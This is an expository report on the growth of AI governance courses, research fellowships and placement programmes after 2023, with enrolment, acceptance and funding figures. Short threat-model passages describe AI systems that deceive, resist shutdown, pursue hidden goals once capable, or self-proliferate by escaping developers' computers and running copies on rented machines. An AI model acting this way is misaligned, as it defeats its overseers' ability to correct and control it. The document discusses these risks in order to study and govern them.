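# The growth of AI governance and evaluation training after 2023

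## What the training tracks are and what existed before 2023

AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the study of them. It became a busy field in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT made the technology hard for governments to ignore, and a small training industry grew up beside it. Students and mid-career professionals can now take free online courses, spend a few months on a supervised research project, or work in a government office while an outside body pays their salary. Some programmes teach the narrower and more technical skill of testing AI models for the ability to do serious harm.

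### The work that people train for

Governance work ranges from abstract to very practical. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke (2022) put strategy research at the abstract end, where people ask which broad goals would improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. Other researchers look for plans that serve those goals. Policy specialists turn the plans into specific proposals that a ministry or company could adopt, such as keeping AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. Advocates and officials then work to get the proposals adopted and carried out. Clarke pointed out that one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless, so the field needs people who know how a particular institution works as well as people who can reason about AI.

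A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack or act on its own for long periods. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the case for building such tests into governance. Its 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits, were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities worth testing, including deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", which covers breaking out of a developer's computers, earning money and running other AI systems on rented machines. Each capability is broken into parts. For cyber-offence, these are finding a weakness in a system, writing code that exploits it, making good decisions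 once inside and avoiding detection.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished tests of what a model can do from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would tend to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown. Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Developers would use the results of both kinds of test to decide whether to start or pause a training run, whether to release a model and with what restrictions, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to guard the system. These decisions tie evaluation to governance. The proposal also creates work outside the AI companies, because Shevlane and colleagues wanted external researchers and independent auditors to test models alongside the developers. They described the existing supply of auditors as "under-developed".

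### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

In a course, many people work through a reading list part-time. The governance course that BlueDot Impact (2023), a nonprofit, ran that summer is typical. It was free and online, and it took about five hours a week for twelve weeks, so participants could keep their jobs. They spent eight weeks on reading and small-group discussion, then four weeks on a project.

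Bootcamps pack practical teaching into days or weeks, though the boundary between bootcamps and courses is loose. BlueDot Impact's *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* has a bootcamp's pace, at three hours a day for five days, but it teaches through guided discussion rather than by having people build or test something, as a bootcamp in the strict sense would.

A fellowship is a bigger commitment on both sides. It is a paid, selective programme of some months to two years, with a mentor or a host office. In a research fellowship the fellow carries out a supervised project. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is a current example: three months in which each participant researches a question of their own choice under expert guidance. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit.)

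In a placement fellowship, the fellow works in a government office or think tank while someone else pays the salary. The format predates ChatGPT. From 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* offered six- or twelve-month placements in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in the Washington area. Fellows got policy training, a mentor and help finding a host. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest philanthropic backer of AI safety work.

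Different resources limit the growth of these formats. A course needs a curriculum and people to lead discussions, so it can grow quickly and cheaply. A research fellowship needs time from senior researchers, who are few. A placement fellowship needs money for a full salary and an office willing to take the fellow. Larger programmes of any kind may also have subject tracks, each with its own mentors and often its own selection process. A programme that began with technical research can add a governance track without changing much else.

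### Threat models

People who design training choose what trainees work on based partly on what they think could go wrong. A threat model describes which AI system could cause a catastrophe, by what route, and through which failures. *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, by Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how developers arrive at a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system leads to disaster. Shah argues that a remedy designed without a development model may not apply to the systems developers build.

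In one threat model that calls for technical research, developers train a system by adjusting it step by step to score better on a set of tasks. The system ends up with a goal that earns high scores in training but differs from what the developers wanted. It behaves well until it is capable enough to pursue that goal against their wishes. Better training methods and ways to detect the wrong goal would help, but a law ordering companies to fix the fault would achieve little if nobody knew how to find it. DeepMind safety researchers compared accounts of this kind in their *Threat Model Literature Review* and judged each one by how well it helped them generate alignment research projects and choose among them.

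Suppose that safety measures exist but require time and money, and that each of several competing companies fears the others will skip them. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, described this problem in a 2023 speech, which the Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He argued that companies might not add guardrails on their own, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do ..." Another research paper on training methods does little to solve this problem, which requires a rule that binds every competitor and someone to enforce it.

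The division is less clean than these examples suggest. Clarke noted that if most of the danger comes from misaligned AI agents, then governance should concentrate on influencing whoever builds them first. The same fear can therefore lead one person to work in a laboratory and another to work in a ministry. A rise in governance training is, by itself, weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind about the danger. They may hold the same beliefs they held in 2021 and see a new opportunity to act on them.

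### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The openings came within a year, and several training programmes responded to them by name.

The British government acted early, though safety was only one of its aims. On 24 April 2023 it put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, named for large AI systems that people can adapt to many tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* focuses on productivity, better public services and British competitiveness, but also covers safety. By June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government's announcement of the appointment, quoted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on the duty to future generations to ensure that AI develops safely.

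On 30 May, between those two announcements, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not.

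Schumer gave his speech on 21 June at an event hosted by the Washington think tank CSIS (2023). He promised a series of AI Insight Forums that autumn, where experts would brief senators on topics including how to guard against doomsday scenarios. He also admitted that Congress was in many ways "starting from scratch" and that even experts were unsure which questions policymakers should ask, which suggested a need to train policy staff. BlueDot Impact was taking applications for its governance course the same week, and its announcement opened with a mention of "increasing interest" in governance as a way to reduce extreme risks.

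The clearest case of an event leading to a programme is TechCongress' *AI Safety Fellowship*. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in government, created it to help federal agencies carry out the long list of tasks in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. The fellowship sought people with at least seven years of technical experience or postgraduate study for one-year posts in agencies, starting in August or September 2024.

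Days after the order, on 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain also launched the first national AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* counted 28 countries at the summit and described policymakers as having "quite abruptly" woken up. It also said governments and companies were struggling to hire or train the experts they needed. GovAI trains such experts, so it had an interest in reporting a shortage, but the TechCongress posts suggest that others saw one too.

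### The career pipeline in May 2023

The field that met this demand was tiny. In January 2022 Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. The guess leaves out officials and academics who worked on AI law for other reasons, but it fairly indicates how few people could mentor a newcomer worried about catastrophe.

The best record of training just before the growth is *AI strategy career pipeline* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), an argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 May 2023. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and many of its members prioritise catastrophic AI risk. Stein-Perlman complained that the route into AI strategy and governance had never been strong and now looked especially weak. Three organisations had no summer research programme planned that year,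 job openings were as few as ever, and nobody had run a governance course for a while. Stein-Perlman attributed some of this to money and mentorship, but most of it to organisations that did not prioritise early-career people, in a community where nobody was responsible for noticing the problem. Technical alignment looked better served because of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with senior mentors.

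Some commenters were more cheerful and named two summer fellowships going ahead in Europe, a placement scheme for EU technology policy in its second round, and the Horizon and RAND fellowships in the United States. The governance course was missing largely because of scheduling. According to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the same team had been busy with its alignment course from February to April, and a staff member replied in the thread that a governance course would launch within a week. One former discussion leader thought the public reading list provided about 90% of the course's value. Stein-Perlman answered that nobody had improved the list much.

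Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, replied on 23 May that he believed GovAI's summer fellowship accepted something like 5% of applicants, and that he expected the rate to fall. Another commenter remarked that 5% is fairly typical for major academic grants. A low rate can simply mean that many people apply. It is more telling that, according to Garfinkel, GovAI now had to turn away "people who actually seem really promising", and that even a larger programme would leave an enormous unmet need.

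Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was more excited about creating permanent jobs than fellowships, because he thought the bigger bottleneck was what people did when a fellowship ended. He saw the same problem for people leaving MATS. Rethink Priorities had cancelled its own fellowship for lack of staff capacity and money, especially after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective-altruist causes.

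More training places would help the applicants whom GovAI was rejecting but, if Wildeford was right, would also leave more people competing for jobs. Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) drew on interviews with a small number of people hiring in the field that June. Every organisation Clarke spoke to was interested in hiring people who could develop concrete policy proposals, because opportunities to get policies adopted had become more frequent. Few candidates could do this work, which requires judging whether a policy is worth having at all and understanding in detail how an institution would implement it. Clarke warned that organisations interested in hiring might not have vacancies. Still, in mid-2023 there was probably a shortage both of jobs for newcomers and of people for demanding jobs.

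Mentors were scarce too, even for a programme with support to offer. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd later reported in Stein-Perlman's thread that the programme had invited seven governance and strategy researchers to mentor in summer 2023, and two had agreed. One took on three trainees and the other took none.

Nobody in the thread counted programmes or tracked what became of applicants, and nearly everyone in it belonged to one community. The thread is useful because almost all of the discussion took place in the week before the extinction statement, and months before the executive order and the summit. GovAI's three-month fellowships had taken 12 people in all of 2022. Wildeford was already worried about where fellows would go next when there were very few of them, so the doubt about jobs predates most of the growth in training.

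How fast did training for governance and evaluation change after the summer of 2023? Who designed the new programmes, and why? The designers may have come to see the danger differently, governments and companies may have started hiring, or funders may have begun paying for the training.

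## Open courses: BlueDot Impact and short governance bootcamps

According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the nonprofit expanded into AI governance in 2023, but its governance course grew out of one from 2021. That summer, a group in Cambridge ran an online seminar on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The lead organiser expected about 50 applications, but more than 250 arrived. Some applicants wanted to study governance, so the organisers put together a short curriculum to replace the last three weeks of the seminar for them.

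The organisers added a separate governance track in the round that began in January 2022. They released its curriculum on 29 November 2021, according to an update to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, their call for applicants. Richard Ngo had written the technical curriculum mainly for people who knew mathematics or computer science, while the governance track was for those considering policy work. The organisers developed it with governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and thanked a contributor named Mauricio for work on it. According to the launch announcement, *AI Governance Course*, they created the track because no introduction to the field could take large numbers of people and still give them depth, accountability and information about careers.

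Open training in AI governance began a full year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 to concentrate on courses alone, according to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*. In 2023 BlueDot Impact designed a new governance course and automated much of the administration. By early 2024, without adding staff, it could start a course in one of its subjects every month, rather than every four or five months.

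### How the twelve-week course worked

BlueDot then ran its courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* describes the 2024 version. Applicants filled in an online form and heard back within a week or two of the deadline. They needed a webcam and enough English to hold a discussion. Staff were looking for policymakers, policy researchers and technical people, but expected at least a quarter of participants to be none of these. They traced 92% of rejections to four mistakes in the application, so many applicants may have been rejected as much for how they filled in the form as for their qualifications. Staff advised applicants to explain what they personally had contributed to past projects and to check that any link to a CV worked.

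In each of the eight reading weeks, a participant did two to three hours of reading and exercises, then joined a two-hour video call with about five others. A facilitator who knew the field led the group through set activities. Participants told BlueDot that they valued these calls more than studying the curriculum alone, which anyone could do for free. The calls are also the hardest part to expand. In 2022 BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people its staff knew. It later hired Teaching Fellows on short contracts to lead five to ten groups each.

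For the final project, participants chose their own topic or took one from a list, worked alone, and met weekly with people on similar projects to get feedback. One project track in the 2023 round covered field-building (drawing people into a subject and supporting them there), according to a participant's outline, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, so some participants were learning to run programmes like the one they were attending.

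BlueDot told graduates about job openings and, with their permission, introduced some of them to recruiters. The route to a job could still be long. Alexandra Souly, who credited a BlueDot course with prompting a career change, won funding to leave a job, went back to university, attended a machine-learning bootcamp and did a research internship before joining the technical staff of the UK AI Safety Institute.

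### Shorter versions and a course for officials

BlueDot has changed the length of the governance course repeatedly.

| Version | Length | Approximate hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| First separate track, 2022 | 11 weeks | 22–44 |
| Redesigned course, 2023–24 | 12 weeks | 60 |
| Fast-Track, early 2025 | 5 days | 15 |
| Version after the 2025 redesign | 5 days or 5 weeks | 25 |
| Late 2026 | 6 days or 6 weeks | 40 |

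The five-day version was the closest BlueDot came to a governance bootcamp. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* lists six rounds between 13 January and 28 February 2025, each with daily reading and a 90-minute discussion in groups of about six. It suited policy professionals who suddenly had to answer questions about AI, and it assumed they already knew how a bill becomes a law. The course had no project, and participants could earn a certificate by doing the reading and attending all five discussions, so the certificate is limited evidence that someone can do governance work.

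Later in 2025 BlueDot Impact decided that its courses were not comprehensive enough, citing the speed of AI progress and in particular o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced the previous December. After interviewing more than 50 experts, it planned four parallel foundation courses in AGI strategy, governance, technical safety and "defensive engineering" (building systems that help society withstand attacks and accidents). It advertised for a governance specialist to design the governance course, recruit for it and place its graduates in jobs. In a description of the courses from this period, BlueDot listed the governance course as 25 hours long and recommended taking the strategy course first.

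By late 2026, BlueDot Impact's governance course had grown again. *Frontier AI Governance* has six units, each with four to five hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion, and no longer requires or recommends taking another course first. The bigger change is the final unit, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, in which participants spend an hour or two writing down what they now believe, what needs doing and what they are suited to do. They commit to one action in the next 30 days and draft a six-month plan, then ask their group for the strongest argument that the plan is wrong. This is a sensible exercise for someone choosing a direction, but the earlier four-week project gave participants something they could show an employer.

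GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* is a narrower option for officials. It runs part-time for twelve weeks, from September to December 2026, and is open to American policy professionals in government and think tanks, with an emphasis on bipartisan participation. Members meet weekly, question experts and get to know one another. BlueDot's courses mix policy professionals with engineers, lawyers and students from many countries. GovAI's programme has a much smaller pool of possible participants, but it can concentrate on American institutions and on contacts who will be useful in Washington.

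### How many people took the courses and finished them

BlueDot Impact reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. Its figure for 2026, over 10,000, appears to be a running total. The growth is real, but the counts are rough. The first three add up to 4,800, which fits the total of about 5,000 that BlueDot gave in 2025. But in March 2024 BlueDot said that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, while its annual figures add up to only 1,300 by the end of 2023. In late 2026 its *AGI Strategy* page gave two totals, 12,000 people trained and "10,000+ alumni".

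None of these totals separates governance from technical safety or biosecurity, so they don't show how many people BlueDot has trained in governance. They also count someone who took a five-day course the same as someone who took a twelve-week one, so part of the growth since 2024 reflects shorter courses.

Completion is even harder to track. In the summer of 2021, about 120 of the 168 people admitted attended at least three quarters of the discussions. BlueDot was not tracking attendance properly at the start of 2023. The best later figures come from its alignment course, which had a similar format. In the round that began in June 2024, BlueDot found that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% in the March round. If governance participants behaved similarly, about half of those who enrolled in the long course did not complete a project.

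### What happened to graduates

BlueDot's most careful study of careers also concerns alignment. BlueDot made 342 offers for its 2022 alignment course, and judged from the application forms that 18 of the recipients already worked on AI safety. In 2024 staff searched for all 342 online, surveyed alumni, and counted 123 recipients who now worked on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

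The increase overstates the course's effect, as BlueDot acknowledged. Of the 105, 85 had already told BlueDot that they hoped to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes that most of them would otherwise be doing something else. Those 20 are about 6% of the people who received offers. BlueDot had no comparison group, although the 108 applicants who received no offer could have served as a rough one. The field was also hiring more people in 2024 than in 2022, so some ambitious applicants would have found jobs without any course.

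Even 6% would be a good return at this price. The course cost £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total, which is about £7,500 for each of the 20 students in that 6%. If the course really changed the direction of only five people, the cost would be around £30,000 each. This calculation doesn't measure how useful those people's work was, but it shows why a funder might accept a programme in which most participants make no change to their careers.

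Later figures are vaguer. In 2025 BlueDot estimated that around 1,000 of its 5,000 trainees worked in "high-impact jobs", without separating those who already had such jobs when they enrolled. In late 2026 it advertised that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but did not define an impactful role or explain how it followed up with graduates. The three proportions (36%, 20% and 25%) measure different things, so they do not show whether the courses became better or worse at placing people.

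80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. BlueDot's courses came first among the training steps they suggested, according to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, also from the nonprofit, reports that several respondents thought one such course or a fellowship could teach someone who was already talented or had one to three years of relevant experience enough about AI to be hired for work other than technical research.

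### The case for and against mass training

By 2024 each place on the governance course cost BlueDot roughly £600, which philanthropy paid for. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* records a grant of $2,468,511 over two years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in August 2024. At £600 each, the grant would have covered about 3,000 places if BlueDot had spent it on nothing else. By early 2024 BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curriculum to run their own courses, and it was also supplying AI safety training materials for British policymakers.

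Open courses can increase competition for fellowships and jobs. GovAI was already turning away promising fellowship applicants in May 2023, before BlueDot's courses grew. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, organisations must sort through growing numbers of applications, some prepared with AI, and applicants may collectively spend thousands of hours competing for a single post. Some graduates look for more training instead. *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course*, the announcement of a second-level course, reported that many people felt lost after an introductory governance course because they knew the basics but not enough to handle international regulation. The organisers had a course to promote, but the problem they described is a plausible result of teaching thousands of people for a few dozen hours each.

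According to BlueDot Impact, employers lack applicants who can lead work independently and who care about AI risk. In interviews for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers told BlueDot staff that they wanted such people, and that someone with a strong record elsewhere did not need several years in the field. BlueDot argues that the main thing newcomers like this lack is context, which a short course can supply, and that finishing the course shows employers they are serious.

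This answers the objection for experienced professionals, and even more fully for officials who return to their existing jobs after the course, since they don't need a new one. It is a much weaker answer for students and recent graduates, because a few dozen hours of reading cannot give them the track record that the hiring managers described. BlueDot's courses have always admitted newcomers as well.

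BlueDot has also begun to offer grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field, and to people starting new projects. By 2026 it had awarded $12.6 million in grants of all kinds. If all of it had gone to career changers at the minimum amount, it would have supported 630 people, about one for every 19 people BlueDot says it has trained.

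## Research fellowships in AI governance: GovAI and the programmes around it

Research fellowships are much more expensive per person than open courses, and far fewer people get one. A place on BlueDot's governance course cost about £600 in 2024. In summer 2026, GovAI paid each fellow in its Washington programme a $21,000 stipend and provided travel support, a desk and three months of expert supervision. GovAI is the best case to examine because it ran fellowships before ChatGPT's release and has published figures on them every year since.

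GovAI (2026) dates its founding to 2016, at Yale University, and it became a nonprofit in 2021. Its *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) shows that the fellowship already lasted three months that year. Emma Bluemke, who managed research at GovAI for about two years, designed much of the programme. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), she took over a "four-person cohort with very little structure" and added regular question sessions with experts, career advice and some hands-on policy work.

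### How a fellowship works

The Washington fellowship that ran from 8 June to 28 August 2026 is typical. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* asked for a written application, followed by an abstract reasoning test, interviews and reference checks. GovAI wanted clear writers with strong reasoning, some relevant expertise, good judgement about which questions are worth researching, and a serious interest in using their careers to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. Applicants did not need a degree, and promising undergraduates could apply.

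GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or its wider network. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal, then about ten weeks on the project. They meet their supervisor every week and show unfinished work to one another. GovAI staff help them decide whether a report, journal article, opinion piece or blog post would be most useful. In Washington, each research manager looks after about ten fellows, according to GovAI.

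Ten weeks is a short time for original research, so it helps if the supervisor can supply a good question. In the winter 2026 cohort, Calvin Duff's supervisor, Oliver Guest, gave him the idea for his project and detailed notes. Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical who spent two years learning Cantonese and written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong, according to AI Frontiers' *Calvin Duff*. He collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays that all predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

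The result was an article, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, which AI Frontiers published on 18 May 2026 after other winter fellows had commented on the work. Duff found that 85% of the Chinese sources took no position on the essays' claims. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news provider translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thought writers and editors had probably made such cuts themselves, since the originals are freely available in China.

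Duff concluded that diplomats talking with Chinese experts can probably skip the basic threat models and move on to concrete measures. The counts show that Chinese readers interested in technology come across these ideas, but not that officials or AI developers act on them. For that step, Duff relied on Matt Sheehan's research into how foreign debates reach Chinese regulators. Still, this is useful work for three months, and it depended on language skills that few AI researchers have.

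Duff went on to another fellowship, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Others find permanent work sooner. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that about 60% of alumni had settled into a longer-term AI governance role a year after the fellowship. Most of the rest were studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including other parts of AI safety. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. The job figure is more useful than these estimates, but GovAI has no comparison group, and people selected for such a competitive fellowship would often have done well anyway.

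### Applicants and places

GovAI publishes the number of applicants and fellows, from which the acceptance rate can be calculated.

| Year | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate | New programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | — | 12 | — | — |
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% | Policy programme pilot |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% | None |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% | Washington fellowship, mentoring pilot for women |
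| 2026 | — | About 100 planned | — | Applied Track, entrepreneur-in-residence posts |

The rates are approximate because some people apply in one year for a fellowship that starts in the next, and the same person may apply more than once. GovAI also reports 81 fellows for 2025 in the main text but 74 in the director's introduction. On either count, fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place.

The acceptance rate fell, as Garfinkel expected, and by 2024 it was about a tenth of the 2023 level. GovAI more than tripled the number of fellows between 2023 and 2025, but applications rose 27-fold.

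GovAI took the jump in 2024 as a sign of growing interest in the field, and noticed more mid- and late-career applicants. Interest had surely grown, but a 14-fold rise in one year probably has other causes too, such as wider advertising or AI tools that make applications quicker to write. Other programmes also attract thousands of applicants. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants (FAS, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026).

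A very low acceptance rate means that staff have to sort through many applications for each place. GovAI added two hiring specialists in 2025, and in November 2026 it was advertising for a head of hiring. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how many of the rejected applicants would have made good researchers.

GovAI needed more supervisors to expand. In 2024 it made much more use of supervisors from outside its staff, which it credited to its fellows' growing skills and the quality of their work. In 2025 it went from two cohorts a year to three by adding one in Washington. It also moved its British office from Oxford to central London, where it had room for larger groups and was closer to policymakers.

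GovAI's total spending, on research as well as training, rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder, and in spring 2024 GovAI expected a new commitment from it to cover most of its expenses for the next two years. Good Ventures records a general-support grant of $2.5 million, made after earlier support in May 2023. GovAI's other donors include Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it has repeatedly said that it relies on too few donors.

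### Research scholars and the policy programme

GovAI's research scholar posts are closer to ordinary jobs. They last a year, and GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026) advertised a salary of £75,000 to £103,500. Scholars usually meet a supervisor weekly and have a separate mentor, according to GovAI. They have more freedom than fellows. According to *Research Scholar*, they can advise policymakers or start a new project as well as do research. GovAI has also lent some of them to the British government's technology department and to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

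GovAI supported 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026. The short fellowship more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the number of fellows grew much faster than the number of year-long scholar posts that some of them might hope to get next. Lennart Heim was one fellow who got such a post. He arrived as a winter fellow with little experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and left after about two years to lead a technical governance team at RAND, a large American research organisation.

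The policy programme was for people who wanted to understand AI policy without leaving their jobs or studies. GovAI piloted it in early 2023 as an eight-week, part-time course on subjects such as regulation, the governance of AI hardware and international cooperation. GovAI invited participants on the recommendation of partner organisations, which saved it from sorting through thousands of applications but favoured people who already knew someone in the field. Most participants had a graduate degree, were studying for one or had at least two years of relevant professional experience.

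GovAI expected to run the next round in April or May 2024, but it ran the second round in 2025, over twelve weeks, and 16 people completed it. The delay may have occurred because GovAI was separating in 2024 from Effective Ventures, the charity that had handled its administration. GovAI launched no new training programme that year, although it had planned at least one. For 2026 it planned another closed round in the spring, followed by the open U.S. AI Policy Program in the autumn.

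### IAPS, Pivotal, Talos and Tarbell

IAPS specialises in policy research. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, including Peter Wildeford, set it up in 2023. IAPS says that by 2024 it had fellows working on subjects such as safeguards for AI agents and ways to audit how people use AI.

The IAPS fellowship resembles GovAI's in length and pay. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers up to 45 places, with $18,000 for fellows and $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. Fellows can take part remotely, but everyone starts with two weeks in Washington. The main difference is that GovAI's research fellows choose their own topics with a supervisor's help, whereas IAPS usually places fellows in a project area where the supervisor is already working, and accepts only a few independent proposals. IAPS fellows therefore have less freedom, but they don't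 need to spend weeks finding a question that others want answered.

More than half of the previous IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by four to twelve weeks. Three months may be too short for many of the projects, or some fellows may have had no job to go to.

Pivotal runs a broader fellowship in London, covering both technical safety and governance. It grew out of CHERI, a Swiss programme for research on existential risks. Its governance fellows work alongside people studying how to make AI models behave as intended. According to GovAI's page *Nicole Wong*, for example, Wong researched Chinese AI governance and catastrophic risk at Pivotal and now helps to run GovAI's fellowships.

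Talos and Tarbell both came from Training for Good, a nonprofit that created programmes for people seeking careers with a large social benefit. Talos began in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which commenters mentioned in Stein-Perlman's thread. It combines training in AI policy with time in Brussels, and helps place fellows at organisations that work on European policy. Fellows need to learn how EU institutions make decisions, and a research paper is not the main goal.

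The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists to cover AI and places them in newsrooms, where editors supervise their reporting. Cillian Crosson, a co-founder of Training for Good, led its creation, and the first fellows started in 2023. Journalism is a different labour market from policy research, with few entry-level jobs, so a subsidised reporter is attractive to an editor. The arrangement also raises a question about independence, because Tarbell's funders have included Open Philanthropy, which has strong views about the dangers of AI.

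### From research papers to work in Washington and Brussels

Researchers built the programmes at GovAI and IAPS, while people from the effective altruism community started Pivotal, Talos and Tarbell. Former officials played a smaller part in the programmes' original design, but they have become important as mentors and fellows. Amanda El-Dakhakhni, an IAPS mentor in 2026, had worked in the Senate and the White House. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. The 28 include a former senior civilian official in the US Army, a Marine Corps pilot, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO and several undergraduates.

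GovAI came to Washington fairly late, and acknowledged that it had spent comparatively little time with American policymakers in 2024. Its first Washington fellowship began in October 2025, and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16 fellows from the second fellowship. GovAI now plans to run two Washington cohorts a year, each with about 20 people.

The move to Washington changed little about the fellowship on paper. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* describes the work in almost the same words as its British counterpart, *Winter Fellowship 2026*, and lists the same possible products. The participants and their intended readers changed more. Applicants to the Washington programme need the right to work in the United States, and GovAI stresses that it wants people from across the political spectrum. Government staff and think-tank researchers may be able to take part while keeping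 their jobs. Fellows in Washington have more reason to choose a question that a congressional office might ask, and a better chance of meeting someone from that office.

In Brussels, the change came from the EU's AI Act, a broad law on AI. Officials and companies needed people who could work out what its requirements meant in practice. Markus Anderljung, who directs policy and research at GovAI, served as a vice-chair in drafting the code that explains how developers of the most powerful models can comply. GovAI alumni have taken jobs at the EU AI Office, which oversees those developers. This work suits someone who has learned to negotiate a text, which three months of independent research may not teach.

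The programmes changed fellows' work more directly by adding tracks outside research. GovAI introduced its Applied Track in London in summer 2026. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited people with experience in communications, events, fundraising and management, and described operations and communications staff as among the most sought-after in the field. GovAI and partner organisations propose the projects. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) supplied some of them in the first summer, according to *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

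IAPS also has an applied track, but uses the term differently. Its applied fellows have run policy workshops, worked on policy memos and helped assess grant applications. Yvette Bourcicot, the former Army official, worked with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, on implementing state AI safety laws and on bringing senior people together to develop ways of verifying what AI developers do. At GovAI, the Research Track suits people who want to take research to policymakers, because its researchers do their own policy engagement.

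## The Horizon Fellowship and the dispute over privately paid staff in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, helps them find posts in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks, and pays their salaries while they work there. Its fellows can work inside a congressional office, whereas GovAI's fellows in Washington write research that such an office might use. Critics on the left and the right have objected to Horizon's arrangement because the fellows advise lawmakers on AI and the programme's first funder has strong views about what lawmakers should do.

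### From application to placement

Applicants for Horizon's 2027 cohort answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to the call reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They don't need policy experience, but competitive candidates can usually show that they know a technology well from a job, research or serious self-study. Each person applies to one track: Congress, the executive branch or think tanks.

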